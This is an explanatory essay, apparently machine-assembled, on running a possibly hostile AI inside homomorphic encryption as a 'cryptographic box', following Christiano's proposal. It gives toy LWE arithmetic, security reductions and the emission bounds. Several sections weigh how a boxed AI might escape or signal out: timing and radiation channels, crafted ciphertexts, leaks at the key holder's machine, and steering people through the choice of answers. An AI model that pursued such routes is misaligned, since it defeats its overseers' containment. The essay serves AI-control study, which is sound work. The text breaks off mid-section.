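# Side channels in and around homomorphically encrypted computation

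## What it means to run an encrypted program, and where information could get out

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on data it cannot read. The machine takes encrypted inputs, works on them without decrypting them, and produces an encrypted result that only the holder of the secret key can open. A scheme that allows any computation is called fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos suggested the idea of homomorphic encryption in 1978, and Craig Gentry built the first scheme that could run computations of any depth about three decades later (Ajorian and Biçer, 2026, *Free-XOR TFHE via Lazy Bootstrapping*).

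Homomorphic encryption is usually meant to protect data from the machine that processes it. *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Ko, 2025) gives the standard example: a client sends encrypted records to a server, the server runs a machine-learning model on them, and only the client can read the result. The same mathematics might also protect the world from a program. In this arrangement, called a cryptographic box, someone encrypts the program itself, runs it on a machine that has no secret key, and decrypts little or nothing of its output. It is an open question whether the boxed program could still get a message out through its running time, its power use, its memory accesses or whatever someone eventually decrypts.

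### Christiano's box

The proposal goes back to *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010). Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined that someone had a design for a self-improving AI called Hal, which might be hostile or indifferent to people. Hal could be clever enough to do something valuable, such as design a second AI whose good intentions a test could certify. The problem is how to let Hal think without letting it act. Removing the screen and network cable isn't enough, because Hal still needs a computer, and computers emit electromagnetic radiation and heat. Christiano thought it hard to say what a superintelligence could do with those emissions.

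Christiano would encrypt Hal's source code and run it encrypted, far from the secret key. Hal can write to an output channel, but that output is also encrypted. After a while, the operators destroy Hal and run an automatic test on the still-encrypted output to check whether it contains the code of an AI that passes certification. The test produces one encrypted bit, which they decrypt. If the answer is no, they stop. If it is yes, they run the certified AI under encryption and decrypt only its output. Christiano guarantees that Hal's run has no computationally detectable effect on the world, since such an effect would let an observer distinguish Hal's encrypted run from that of a harmless program, which would break the encryption.

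Readers criticized the friendliness test more than the box. One argued that people able to verify that an AI designed by a hostile superintelligence was friendly could very probably have built a friendly one themselves. Christiano replied that "the weak point of the scheme is the friendliness test, not the quarantine", and suggested a fallback of giving the boxed AI only problems with a unique answer that a computer can check. If several answers would pass the check, the AI can influence people through which one it picks.

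Christiano also noticed a physical leak that the encryption does not cover. Some machine has to compute with the secret key. That machine also emits radiation, from which a sufficiently powerful AI with enough sensor data might recover the key. The suggested remedies were to do those computations on a quantum computer or, for the "fantastically paranoid", to shred the key.

The idea has since appeared in other forms. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of work on keeping artificial general intelligence safe, mentions in passing that such a system could be boxed by encrypting it homomorphically. Its predictions and actions would come out encrypted, and a human operator with the secret key would decide when to read them. That passage prompted the work in *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (Terrisse, 2023), which uses the name "malign computation problem"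 for the underlying task of running a program that may be a superintelligence without letting it destroy the world.

These versions differ a good deal in how much they decrypt. The survey's operator may decrypt anything at any time. Christiano decrypts one bit, and then perhaps the output of an AI that has passed a test. Terrisse wants to run dangerous programs while learning nothing about them or their outputs. A program whose output is never decrypted does no useful work, so the only benefit is that a program somebody was going to run anyway runs under encryption instead.

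### A ciphertext in small numbers

An FHE scheme has four operations. Key generation makes a secret key and some public material. Encryption turns a message into a ciphertext. Evaluation computes on ciphertexts using only the public material. Decryption uses the secret key to turn a ciphertext back into a message. The key holder is the person or machine that has the secret key. The evaluator is the machine that does the evaluation and does not have the secret key.

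Most FHE rests on a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which is to solve linear equations that contain small random errors. A toy version does all arithmetic modulo 64, so 65 counts as 1 and −11 counts as 53. Its messages are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and it multiplies each by a scaling factor Δ = 16 before encrypting, which spaces them out at 0, 16, 32 and 48.

For key generation, the key holder picks a short secret vector, say s = (1, 0, 1). To encrypt the message 1, the key holder draws a random vector a = (13, 50, 27) and a small random error e = 2, and computes

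b = a·s + Δm + e = 40 + 16 + 2 = 58.

Here a·s is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, 13 + 0 + 27 = 40. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b), with a = (13, 50, 27) and b = 58. To decrypt it, the key holder computes a·s again and subtracts it from b, which leaves 58 − 40 = 18. Rounding 18 to the nearest multiple of 16 gives 16, and dividing by 16 recovers the message, 1.

The random vector makes the same message encrypt differently every time. The error protects the key. Without it, an attacker could get one exact linear equation in the unknown s from each ciphertext of a known message, and could solve for the key with a handful of them. No one knows an efficient way to do this when the equations contain errors and the vectors are far longer than three entries. The toy key has only eight possible values, so anybody could try them all. Cryptographers also make a slightly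 stronger assumption, which Ajorian and Biçer call decision-LWE, that nobody can efficiently tell the values b from random numbers.

In this version only the key holder can encrypt. Ko also describes a public-key version, in which the key holder publishes a noisy product of the secret key and a random vector, and anyone can encrypt by combining this product with their own fresh randomness.

### Adding, and what it does to the noise

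Take a second ciphertext, this time of the message 2, with a = (31, 8, 45) and error 3. Here a·s is 76, which is 12 modulo 64, so b = 12 + 32 + 3 = 47. The evaluator now adds the two ciphertexts, entry by entry:

- the vectors add to (44, 58, 72), which is (44, 58, 8) modulo 64;
- the last numbers add to 58 + 47 = 105, which is 41.

The evaluator did this without knowing s or either message. To decrypt, the key holder computes a·s = 44 + 8 = 52 and subtracts it from 41, which gives −11, or 53 modulo 64. The nearest multiple of 16 is 48, which is 3 times 16, so the decrypted result is 3, the sum of the messages 1 and 2.

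But 53 is five away from 48, because adding the ciphertexts also added their errors of two and three. This error is called the ciphertext's noise, and decryption works only while it stays below Δ/2, which is 8 here. Suppose the evaluator adds one more ciphertext, an encryption of 0 with an error of 4. The sum should still be 3, but decryption now gives 57, which is closer to 64 than to 48. Since 64 wraps around to 0, the key holder reads 0 and gets no warning of the mistake.

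The evaluator has to estimate the noise, because measuring it takes the secret key. Ajorian and Biçer's own scheme computes the exclusive-or of two bits by plain addition and cleans a ciphertext only when the estimated room for more additions runs low. Decryption exposes the exact noise to the key holder, who in the example sees the 5 as well as the 3.

Multiplication causes more problems than addition. Decryption computes b − a·s, in which each entry of the secret key appears once. Multiplying two such expressions produces products of key entries, such as s₁s₁ and s₁s₂. According to *Quantum Blind Rotation for Fast Functional Bootstrapping* (2024), multiplying two ciphertexts under a key of n entries gives a ciphertext under a longer key of n² + n + 1 entries. The toy key would grow to 13 entries, and another multiplication would make it far longer. To bring the ciphertext back to its old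 size, the evaluator needs the key holder to supply encryptions of the key entries and of their products. The noise also grows exponentially under multiplication, rather than linearly as it does under addition.

### Bootstrapping

Leveled schemes handle noise by setting the maximum depth of the computation in advance and choosing parameters large enough to tolerate the resulting noise. A computation with no depth limit needs a way to remove noise. Decryption removes it, because the rounding step discards the error, but the evaluator can't decrypt.

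Gentry got around this by having the evaluator run decryption homomorphically. The key holder publishes an encryption of the secret key. The evaluator uses it to carry out the decryption steps on the noisy ciphertext as a computation on encrypted data, which produces a fresh ciphertext of the same message. The fresh ciphertext's noise comes from the bootstrapping itself and, according to Ajorian and Biçer, is essentially unrelated to the earlier noise.

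TFHE, a scheme designed for fast computation on single bits, does this with a lookup table, and the toy numbers show how. Picture a circular table with 64 places, where places 40 to 55 all hold the answer 3, because every number in that range rounds to 48. Decrypting the sum above means finding out what stands at place 53. The evaluator knows b = 41, so it turns the table forward by 41. For each entry of a it must then turn the table back by that amount if the matching key entry is 1, and leave it alone if the key entry is 0. It does not know which. It has an encryption of each key entry, though, and that is enough to compute an encrypted table that is correct either way. With s = (1, 0, 1) the table goes back 44, skips the 58, goes back 8, and stops at place 53. The evaluator copies out the entry now at the front, which is an encrypted 3, and the error of 5 has gone. The name for this is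 blind rotation. (In the real scheme half a turn of the table flips the sign of its entries, and TFHE keeps a spare bit in the message to allow for that.)

The evaluation key is everything the evaluator needs from the key holder to multiply and bootstrap. It is public, and it consists largely of the secret key in encrypted form. The secret key is commonly encrypted under itself, in which case the evaluation key's safety depends on an extra assumption called circular security.

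### How a program becomes data

So far, only the messages are encrypted. The evaluator still has to know whether to add or multiply next, so to hide a program, we have to encode it as data and encrypt that too.

Take the smallest possible program, a logic gate with two input bits x and y. There are sixteen such gates, and four bits describe each of them: the outputs t₀, t₁, t₂ and t₃ for the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). One formula runs them all:

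output = t₀(1−x)(1−y) + t₁(1−x)y + t₂x(1−y) + t₃xy.

For any inputs, three of the four terms are zero and the other equals its table bit. The evaluator can compute the formula with the four table bits encrypted along with x and y. The table (0, 0, 0, 1) gives an AND gate and (0, 1, 1, 0) gives an exclusive-or, but the evaluator performs the same additions and multiplications in both cases. It also has to go through all four table entries, because picking out the right one would require knowing x and y.

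A full interpreter works the same way on a larger scale. The boxed program and its memory are encrypted data. The interpreter is a public circuit that fetches an instruction, carries it out and updates the memory, and the evaluator applies this circuit repeatedly. Addition and multiplication modulo 2 are exclusive-or and AND, which (with a constant 1) are enough to build any circuit, so the evaluator can in principle run any boxed program, though the slowdown is enormous. Christiano notes that the evaluator learns the length of the source code. It also knows how many steps it ran, since someone had to tell it when to stop.

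For a neural network, the natural choice is to make the layout public, meaning the sequence of sums and products, and to encrypt the weights, the numbers that training produces. An observer then knows the network's size and how its layers connect, but learns nothing about the weights.

Program obfuscation also hides how a program works, but anyone can run the scrambled code on inputs of their choice and get the answers in plain text. That protects a trade secret inside the code, but it would not contain Hal, who could put anything into the answers. A homomorphically encrypted program outputs ciphertexts, which are unreadable until the key holder decrypts them. The difference matters for Christiano's most cautious variant, in which the operators shred the key and nobody can then decrypt the final message. Christiano accepts that another cryptographic tool would have to reveal that one message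 and no other. Such a tool would have to do part of what obfuscation does.

### What "cannot read" means

Cryptographers define secrecy through a game between an attacker and a referee.

1. The referee generates the keys and gives the attacker everything public, including the evaluation key.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length.
3. The referee tosses a coin, encrypts one of the two messages accordingly, and hands over the ciphertext.
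4. The attacker computes for as long as is feasible and guesses which message it was.

A scheme has semantic security, also called IND-CPA (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack), if no efficient attacker can beat the one-half success rate of blind guessing by more than a negligible amount. The attacker's advantage is negligible if, as the keys get longer, it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of their length.

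In the security game for a cryptographic box, one message can be Hal and the other an equally long program that does nothing. The attacker must not be able to tell which program it is running, even if it does everything the evaluator can do, including running the interpreter on the ciphertext for days.

If a scheme always encrypts a message the same way, an attacker can tell which of two messages was encrypted by encrypting both and comparing the results. Evaluation can also leak information. The 2023 plan relied on a scheme for quantum computers that was supposed to offer perfect secrecy, meaning secrecy that holds against unlimited computing power and needs no unproven assumption such as LWE. Terrisse later found that one of the scheme's basic gates, which flips a target bit when a control bit is 1, left the ciphertext unchanged whenever the control bit was 0. The evaluator could therefore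 learn the control bit by checking whether the ciphertext had changed.

The security game does not model an attacker who sees a decrypted result, gets near the machine that holds the secret key, or watches what the key holder does after reading an answer, though all of these can happen in a real system.

### Eavesdropping and signalling

In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory jumped whenever a certain cipher machine was running. The machine, the 131-B2, combined each message with a one-time pad, a cipher that is provably unbreakable when used properly. The jumps revealed the message, although nobody had designed the machine to transmit it. This is an example of a side channel, a physical or operational trace of a computation, such as its timing, power draw or radiation, that reveals something about the data.

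A covert channel is a trace that a program deliberately modulates to send a message. The term comes from Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which considers a customer running somebody else's program on private data. The program, which Lampson calls the service, does its job but may also smuggle the data out to the program's owner. Preventing this is the confinement problem. The malign computation problem is recognizably a descendant, with the whole outside world in place of the program's owner.

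Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with obvious ones, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can read. The service can also encode data in the bill it sends, or signal by reading files. If the system refuses to let one program write to a file while another has it open, the service can set a bit by opening or closing a file, and the owner can test the bit by trying to open the same file for writing. Three such files, one for the data and two to keep time, can carry a steady stream of bits. The service can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use while a second program measures how the whole system speeds up and slows down. That channel is noisy and probably slow, but Lampson points out that a suitable code gets the message through however small the effects are, "provided they are not zero".

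Lampson used "covert" only for paths that no one meant to carry information at all, such as the system load, and put stored files and the bill in separate classes. Later usage of "covert" also includes stored files.

Cutting the service off from every other program would be sufficient, but Lampson thought it quite impractical. His alternative, which he called masking, was to have the caller decide in advance what goes into each channel and the operating system enforce it, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk accesses. Where that is too inefficient, one can instead limit how many bits leak. A cryptographic box gets something like masking from its construction, because the public interpreter sets a schedule that the boxed program cannot change.

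For any trace, we need to ask whether it can vary with secret data and who could make it vary. If the evaluator only follows the public schedule, the boxed program can modulate very little. The key holder's machine is more exposed. It handles the secret key in the clear, as the 131-B2 did its messages, and during decryption it works on ciphertexts whose contents the boxed program has chosen. The same trace from that machine can therefore be both a side channel and a covert channel.

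| Stage | Who carries it out | What that machine holds | Traces it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key generation | Key holder | The secret key; the evaluation key before its release | Time, power and radiation that may depend on the secret key; the published evaluation key |
| Encryption | Key holder, or anyone with a public encryption key | The boxed program in plain form; the fresh random numbers; the secret key if the scheme has no public encryption key | Time, power and radiation that may depend on the program or the key; the length of the ciphertext |
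| Evaluation | Evaluator | Ciphertexts, the evaluation key and the public interpreter; no secret key | Running time, power, heat, radiation and memory addresses; the number of steps; the size of the output |
| Decryption | Key holder | The secret key, the output ciphertext, the result and the leftover noise | Time, power and radiation that may depend on the secret key; the result itself; whatever the key holder visibly does next |

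## Why the physical emissions of encrypted evaluation say nothing about the program

An evaluator draws power, warms up and radiates like any other computer. The case for ignoring these emissions is that the evaluator holds nothing secret. Its memory contains the evaluation key and the interpreter, which are public, and ciphertexts, which the attacker in the security game can already keep and study. Someone outside with an antenna gets, at best, a noisy copy of this data, and the encryption already has to be secure against an attacker who has an exact copy.

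Cryptographers use the same argument whenever a client sends encrypted data to a server. *Lecture 7*, notes from a University of Toronto course, treats the client's security as the easy part. The server runs a publicly computable algorithm on a ciphertext, so the client's security follows from the semantic security of the encryption. In a cryptographic box, the encrypted data is a program that may be trying to signal.

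### The reduction

The proof shows by reduction that anyone who could learn about the program from the emissions could also break the encryption. Suppose an observer can tell from the emissions whether the machine is running P₀ or P₁, two programs of equal length. P₀ might be Hal, the AI in Christiano's example, and P₁ a program that does nothing.

We can measure how well the observer does by its advantage. *SoK* (Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) defines an attacker's advantage as the difference between the probability that it answers "1" when the ciphertext hides the first message and the probability that it answers "1" when the ciphertext hides the second. Random guessing has an advantage of 0, and an attacker that is never wrong has an advantage of 1. An attacker that is right three times out of four for each message has an advantage of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

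Now write everything the machine gives off as a function:

emissions = L(c, ek, r).

Here c is the ciphertext of the program, ek is the evaluation key, and r is fresh randomness such as thermal noise in the chip and jitter in its clock. The interpreter is built into the function L because it is the same for every program. The intermediate ciphertexts are not separate inputs to L because the evaluator computes them all from c and ek. An attacker in the security game can then do the following.

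1. It submits P₀ and P₁ as its two messages and receives c, which encrypts one of them.
2. It runs the interpreter on c for as many steps as the evaluator would.
3. It draws r at random and computes L(c, ek, r).
4. It passes the result to the observer and gives the observer's answer as its own.

The simulated emissions have exactly the same probability distribution as the real ones, so the observer does equally well with either. The attacker therefore has the same advantage as the observer, and this advantage is negligible if the encryption is secure.

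None of these steps depends on the kind of emission. L could output a power trace, the sound of the fan, the timing of every memory access, or even the machine's entire memory at every clock cycle, and the proof would still hold. An observer who switches instruments partway through, based on the first readings, also gains nothing, because the attacker can simulate each reading in turn.

The observer doesn't have to be a person with an instrument. The guarantee in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* covers any detectable effect on the world, and the reduction gives that a precise meaning. Let the observer be the world for a year after the run, and let its answer be whether a disaster occurred. If running Hal under encryption made a disaster one percentage point likelier than running the do-nothing program under encryption, that answer would have an advantage of 0.01, which would be a spectacular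 break of the scheme. (The attacker would have to simulate the world for a year, which stretches the word "efficient".)

The emissions can still be large and even dangerous. The machine might overheat and catch fire, but it would be just as likely to do so while running the do-nothing program.

The comparison also assumes that people know the same things in both cases. Operators who know that they encrypted Hal may act differently from operators who know that they encrypted something harmless, and encryption can't prevent that. One of Christiano's readers worried about how a hostile AI running in a box would affect people psychologically. Christiano answered that running it this way is no worse than having its code exist, but agreed that the code's existence is probably dangerous.

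### What a power trace shows

Engineers often model a chip's power draw by the Hamming weight of the binary word it is handling, which is the number of 1s in the word. In this model, the chip draws the most power when the word is all 1s.

In the toy scheme, the ciphertext of the message 1 was the vector (13, 50, 27) and the number 58. In six-bit binary these are 001101, 110010, 011011 and 111010, so an observer with a perfect power meter reads the weights 3, 3, 4, 4. If the message had been 2, with the same random vector and the same error, the last number would have been 40 + 32 + 2 = 74, which is 10 modulo 64, or 001010 in binary. The observer would have read 3, 3, 4, 2.

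So the trace does change with the message, and it might seem that a final 4 points to the message 1. It would, if the observer knew that the masking term a·s was 40. But computing a·s takes the secret key. To anyone without the key, the masking term in a full-size scheme looks like a random number, and so does the sum of the mask, the message and the error. Of the 64 possible values of that sum, 15 have weight 4. A weight of 4 therefore turns up with probability 15/64 if the message is 1 and with probability 15/64 if the message is 2. (The toy key itself is short enough to guess.)

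Suppose a ciphertext fills 1,024 words of 64 bits, or 65,536 bits in total. About half of them are 1s, so the total weight is around 32,768, with a standard deviation of 128. This holds whether the ciphertext encrypts a 0 or a 1. Attackers who measure a device's power draw usually average many measurements to remove noise. Here, averaging only improves their estimate of the weight of one particular ciphertext, which they could compute exactly from a copy of the file.

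An unencrypted program could turn the same chip into a crude transmitter by loading words of all 1s and words of all 0s, which have weights of 64 and 0. Under encryption, each of those bits becomes a separate ciphertext with a weight near 32,768, whether the bit is 0 or 1.

An observer can learn from the trace which processor the machine uses, which encryption scheme and parameters it runs, how large the encrypted program is, and when the run started and stopped. If the operators run the same ciphertext twice, the observer can probably tell from the matching traces. A do-nothing program of equal length, run on the same schedule, would reveal all the same facts.

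The evaluator's hardware may take different amounts of time on different ciphertexts. If a processor multiplies faster when a word contains many 0s, the running time depends on c, and L must also describe this dependence.

### A terabyte program and a year-long run

"Negligible" describes how an attacker's advantage shrinks as keys get longer, but a real box has one key length, so its operators need a numerical bound. Suppose the key holder encrypts a one-terabyte program (8 × 10¹² bits, or about 2⁴³) bit by bit, and no attacker can tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1 with an advantage above 2⁻¹²⁸.

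To get a bound for the whole program, start with P₀ and change one bit at a time until it has become P₁. This takes at most 2⁴³ changes. Each program in the chain differs from its neighbor in a single bit. If an observer could tell two neighbors apart with an advantage above 2⁻¹²⁸, an attacker could use that observer to recognize a single encrypted bit, preparing all the other bits itself with the public encryption key. The observer's advantage between the two ends of the chain can't exceed the sum of the advantages along it, so it is at most

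2⁴³ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁸⁵,

or about 2.6 × 10⁻²⁶. Cryptographers call this a hybrid argument. Bits that are the same in both programs add nothing to the sum, and neither does a large library of data that both programs receive.

However, the figure of 2⁻¹²⁸ leaves out the attacker's running time. By a common convention, a scheme has 128-bit security if every attacker's running time divided by its advantage is at least 2¹²⁸. An advantage of 2⁻¹²⁸ is therefore the limit for an attacker that stops almost immediately, but the attacker in the reduction has to carry out the whole evaluation.

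A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second performs about 2⁸⁵ in a year. An attacker with that much computation may have an advantage of up to 2⁸⁵ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴³ on each bit. Over 2⁴³ bits the bound adds up to 1, the largest possible advantage, so it no longer limits the attacker.

| Length of run at 10¹⁸ operations per second | Operations | Bound for a terabyte program, 128-bit security | The same, 256-bit security |
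|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 2⁶⁰ | 2⁻²⁵ | 2⁻¹⁵³ |
| One day | 2⁷⁶ | 2⁻⁹ | 2⁻¹³⁷ |
| One year | 2⁸⁵ | 1 | 2⁻¹²⁸ |

These figures are still too favorable to the box, because the attacker also has to simulate the emissions. If a detailed simulation of the chip takes 2³⁰ operations for every operation the chip performs, each bound gets worse by a factor of 2³⁰. 256-bit security leaves plenty of room for that loss, but 128-bit security leaves none, even for a run of one second.

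Nobody knows a way to extract information about the program from a year of honest evaluation, even when the security bound is too weak to rule one out. But the box is attractive because it comes with a proof, and the proof covers long runs only if the operators choose the security level with the length of the run in mind. Larger parameters make the ciphertexts bigger and the evaluation slower, which slightly increases the running time that the parameters have to cover.

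### What the proof assumes

The evaluator must hold neither the secret key nor the random numbers used to encrypt the program. If it used the key, its emissions would depend on the key, and the attacker in the game could not simulate them. The random numbers hide the message, and the encrypting machine has to handle them. *RevEAL* (Aydin, Karabulut et al.) extracted an entire message from one power measurement of the encryption step in an older version of Microsoft's SEAL library. The key holder therefore has to encrypt Hal on another machine.

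Ordinary servers usually hold a key for something. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (Drean, Jepsen and colleagues, 2024) presents Argos, a system that keeps the server's processor free of secrets. Argos runs homomorphic computations and certifies to the client that it ran the right one. Designers have tried to provide this certification with secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside a processor, but attackers have repeatedly used side channels to steal the keys that enclaves use to sign their certificates. A survey cited in the paper covers 43 such attacks.

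Argos keeps its signing key on a separate chip and treats the entire state of the evaluation as public, so its designers removed side-channel protections from the security software they adapted. An attacker who freezes the memory chips and reads them out, a serious threat to most servers, gets only ciphertexts. The attacker could learn about the signing key only from the time the separate chip takes to respond, and the designers prevent this by requiring cryptographic code whose running time doesn't depend on the key. The prototype ran homomorphic evaluation about 3% slower than an unprotected machine. Argos protects a client's data from a snooping server, but the same reasoning about the processor applies to a box.

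The reduction also needs one public circuit for all programs of a given length. If the interpreter did less work for some programs than for others, the attacker wouldn't know which version to run, because it doesn't know which program it has received. The emissions would then depend on the program directly, not only through its ciphertext.

Another assumption concerns physics. The attacker has to compute the emissions, so they must be efficiently computable from what the machine contains. Micali and Reyzin (2003), in *Physically Observable Cryptography*, proposed this as a general principle. They were responding to attacks that broke provably secure systems by measuring power and radiation, which the proofs had ignored, and they set out five informal axioms about how computers leak:

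- Computation leaks information, and only computation does. Data sitting untouched in storage is safe.
- The same computation leaks different information on different computers.
- What leaks depends on the measurement, and the observer may choose each measurement in the light of earlier ones.
- Leakage is local. It depends on the past only through the machine's present state.
- Anyone who knew the machine's internal configuration, the chosen measurement and some randomness outside anybody's control could efficiently compute whatever leaks.

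The security of a cryptographic box depends only on the axiom that leakage can be computed efficiently from the computer's internal configuration. It doesn't require safe storage, because stored ciphertexts may leak as freely as those in use. Leakage may also differ between computers and between measurements, since the attacker simulates the particular computer and measurement. Nor does leakage have to be local, because the attacker simulates the run from the beginning.

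It seems safe to assume that heat, power use and radio waves can be computed efficiently. If some emission had quantum features that ordinary computers can't simulate, the attacker would need a quantum computer, and the scheme would have to resist attackers who have one. Christiano believed that Gentry's scheme did, although this was a conjecture. Simulating the whole world for a year requires a stronger assumption, that the world, including its people, can't do anything far beyond what a large computer could do.

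Finally, the emissions are uninformative only if nobody outside can break the encryption. An observer who can break it doesn't need sophisticated analysis of emissions, and a boxed program could leave messages for such an observer in its own memory. The same is true of anyone who has the secret key. If a power trace is detailed enough to reconstruct the ciphertexts, the key holder could use it to read everything the program is doing, though it would be useless to anyone without the key.

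Several readers of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* doubted that a code designed by humans could hold a superintelligence. Christiano replied that the guarantee could fail if the proof contained a mistake, physics differed from what physicists expect, the underlying problem were easy for quantum computers, or the best attack were faster than anyone estimated. Each of these is either true or false before anyone switches the AI on, and Christiano concluded that "there is no opportunity for an AI to outthink me if I am right."

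This seems correct as far as evaluation goes. If Hal discovered a fast attack on LWE while running, the discovery would be encrypted data in the evaluator's memory. The larger problem would be the existence of such an attack, because someone outside might find it too.

### Attempts to signal from inside

Commenters on Christiano's post proposed several ways to get a message out. Most of these proposals treat the boxed program as an ordinary program that controls the processor it runs on.

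Years after the post appeared, one reader brought up timing attacks, along with Meltdown and Spectre, two hardware flaws that let programs read memory they shouldn't be able to access. The reader suggested that an AI that could pause its computation could send Morse code by alternating pauses with long and short bursts of work. If it had no pause instruction, a tight loop might work instead.

Christiano answered that it is impossible to give a homomorphically encrypted computation the ability to pause. Suppose the interpreter is running a program whose next instruction is either "wait" or "multiply". The evaluator can't see which, so it computes the result of every possible instruction and uses the encrypted instruction code to keep the right one, just as the formula for a logic gate went through all four table entries. Christiano noted that this is also why encrypted computation is slow.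 The evaluator takes the same steps whether the instruction is "wait" or "multiply". When a program in a tight loop keeps returning to the same few encrypted positions in its code, the evaluator still applies the same circuit at the same pace.

In response to the reader's comparison with timing attacks, Christiano said that the danger lies in the computer doing the encryption, not the one running the encrypted program. Security models usually treat the encrypting computer as "a magical computer" that leaks nothing, but real computers do leak information. The models already treat the computer running the encrypted program as an adversary, so its leaks don't violate any assumption. Christiano added that the cryptography in the post was fine but that he no longer endorsed the proposal or found it interesting.

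Christiano's scheme encrypts both the code and the data, and the evaluator computes both branches every time, so an observer can't see which branch the program took. Christiano said an onlooker can't even tell whether the AI has given up and is doing nothing. An earlier reader thought an observer might be able to follow a program's flow without reading its contents, which would let the AI encode a threat in its pattern of branches. That would work if the scheme encrypted only the data and the evaluator could see which branch the program took. The reader then agreed that the scheme works in theory if the program and data both stay encrypted throughout.

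Another reader imagined the AI discovering that the processor's conditional jump instruction, jnz, gives off a little radiation. The AI might then use this radiation to tamper with a Wi-Fi signal and reach another computer, though the reader admitted that the example was made up. Christiano explained that the AI's code is the encrypted input, so only the interpreter runs directly on the processor, and the AI cannot control when the interpreter executes a jump. Another commenter likewise said that the instruction's timing and results are both "on the other side of a computationally hard problem".

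A more technical proposal was that an AI that knows the public key could encrypt random messages until one of the ciphertexts looks meaningful, then put that ciphertext where an observer will see it. Christiano agreed that this can succeed with some schemes. With RSA, a widely used public-key cipher, it is easy to find a message whose encryption begins with 001001. But homomorphic encryption mixes fresh random numbers into every encryption, and an AI that doesn't know those numbers can't predict what its own ciphertexts look like. The random numbers have to come from a source that doesn't leak, and Christiano preferred fresh quantum randomness.

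The proposal also confuses the ciphertexts Hal computes inside the box, which are just data Hal is working on, with the ciphertexts the evaluator handles. If Hal writes 001001 to its memory, the evaluator handles six separate ciphertexts, each of which looks random.

The proof also covers a stronger attack, in which Hal is given a recording of its own ciphertexts and so knows what they look like. In the version of the security game that Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan use, the attacker may submit many pairs of messages, choosing each pair after seeing the ciphertexts for the earlier ones. To simulate the feedback, the attacker submits the recording as both messages of a new pair and receives it back encrypted. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and Hal still can't signal. Hal may be able to work out what the evaluator's memory will contain, but it can't change those contents, because the starting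 ciphertexts and the public circuit already determine them.

### When the answer has to come out in the clear

Cryptographers have also used computation on ciphertexts to protect secret keys on machines that leak information. An algorithm containing the key runs many times while an observer measures the machine. Unlike the evaluator of a box, this machine has to produce readable answers.

Rothblum (2012), in *On Leakage-Resilient Cryptography*, explains that no general method can protect every program against even one bit of arbitrary leakage per run. This follows from a theorem about obfuscation. For some functions with a built-in secret key, anyone who has any circuit for the function can compute a certain bit of the key, even though that bit looks random to someone who sees only inputs and outputs. A machine that computes such a function in the clear contains a circuit for it, so a leak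 that may depend on the machine's entire state can reveal the bit. For some functions with a k-bit key, k one-bit leaks are enough to recover the whole key.

A box's evaluator can leak its entire memory without contradicting this theorem. The memory contains a circuit that computes encrypted answers. An observer would need the secret key, which is on another machine, to turn that circuit into one for the function itself.

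Juma and Vahlis (2010), in *On Protecting Cryptographic Keys Against Continual Leakage*, get as close to this situation as readable answers allow. They store the algorithm's key under fully homomorphic encryption and split each run into two parts. In the large part, the machine evaluates the whole algorithm on the encrypted key. In the small part, it decrypts the answer. They adopt Micali and Reyzin's axiom that only the part of memory in active use leaks. A cryptographic box doesn't need this axiom, but their design does, because anyone who measured the ciphertext and the decryption key together could decrypt. The design also needs a small, leak-free hardware device that produces random samples independent of the protected key.

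In *Securing Computation Against Continuous Leakage*, Goldwasser and Rothblum break the computation into much smaller pieces. They split the bit on each wire of a circuit into a public bit and a hidden bit, whose exclusive-or is the true value. The hidden bit stays encrypted under a separate key for each wire. For every gate, the machine combines the encrypted hidden bits homomorphically and decrypts only the public bit of the output.

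Suppose a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, receives two 1s. The first might consist of a public 0 and a hidden 1, and the second of a public 1 and a hidden 0. The true output is 0, so if the output wire's hidden bit is 1, the machine decrypts a public bit of 1. An observer who sees the public bits 0, 1 and 1 learns nothing about the true values, because a random hidden bit masks each one.

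Both designs have to limit how much leaks, while a box's evaluator needs no such limit. Goldwasser and Rothblum explain that the limit is necessary because an observer who has recorded enough of a ciphertext can wait until the machine loads the key, then choose a measurement that uses the key to decrypt the recording. Their machine therefore keeps replacing its keys and ciphertexts. Each small step can leak up to a constant fraction of the security parameter, the number that sets the length of the keys.

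The amount of leakage that Juma and Vahlis's design can withstand depends on the strength of its homomorphic encryption. *How to Compute in the Presence of Leakage* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2012) states that the design withstands L bits of leakage from each part if no attacker can break the encryption in time exponential in L. If the encryption is only known to resist polynomial-time attackers, L can grow no faster than the logarithm of the security parameter. Goldwasser and Rothblum's own 2012 design does without the special hardware and the unproven hardness assumptions, but it still assumes that only computation leaks and that the leakage from each step is capped.

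## Branches and memory access: making every operation independent of the data

The proof that an evaluator's emissions reveal nothing about the program requires the evaluator to run the same public circuit for every program of a given length. Cryptographers call this data-oblivious execution because the sequence of operations and memory addresses doesn't depend on the data. Ordinary programs instead skip unneeded code and fetch only the memory cells they use, so anyone who times them or watches their memory traffic can learn something about what they are doing.

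Programmers must take care to write oblivious code for an ordinary processor, because the processor can branch on a secret. An evaluator can't, because it holds the branch condition as a ciphertext. Designers of FHE chips take advantage of this by having a compiler schedule each part of the chip in advance, so the chip needs no circuitry for stalling. But oblivious execution requires so much computation that designers are tempted to let the evaluator see a little of what the program is doing.

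### Replacing a branch with a selection

Suppose a program sets y to x − 10 if x is greater than 10, and to 2x otherwise. The evaluator computes both sides. Call the first result a and the second b, and let c be 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The result is

r = c·a + (1−c)·b.

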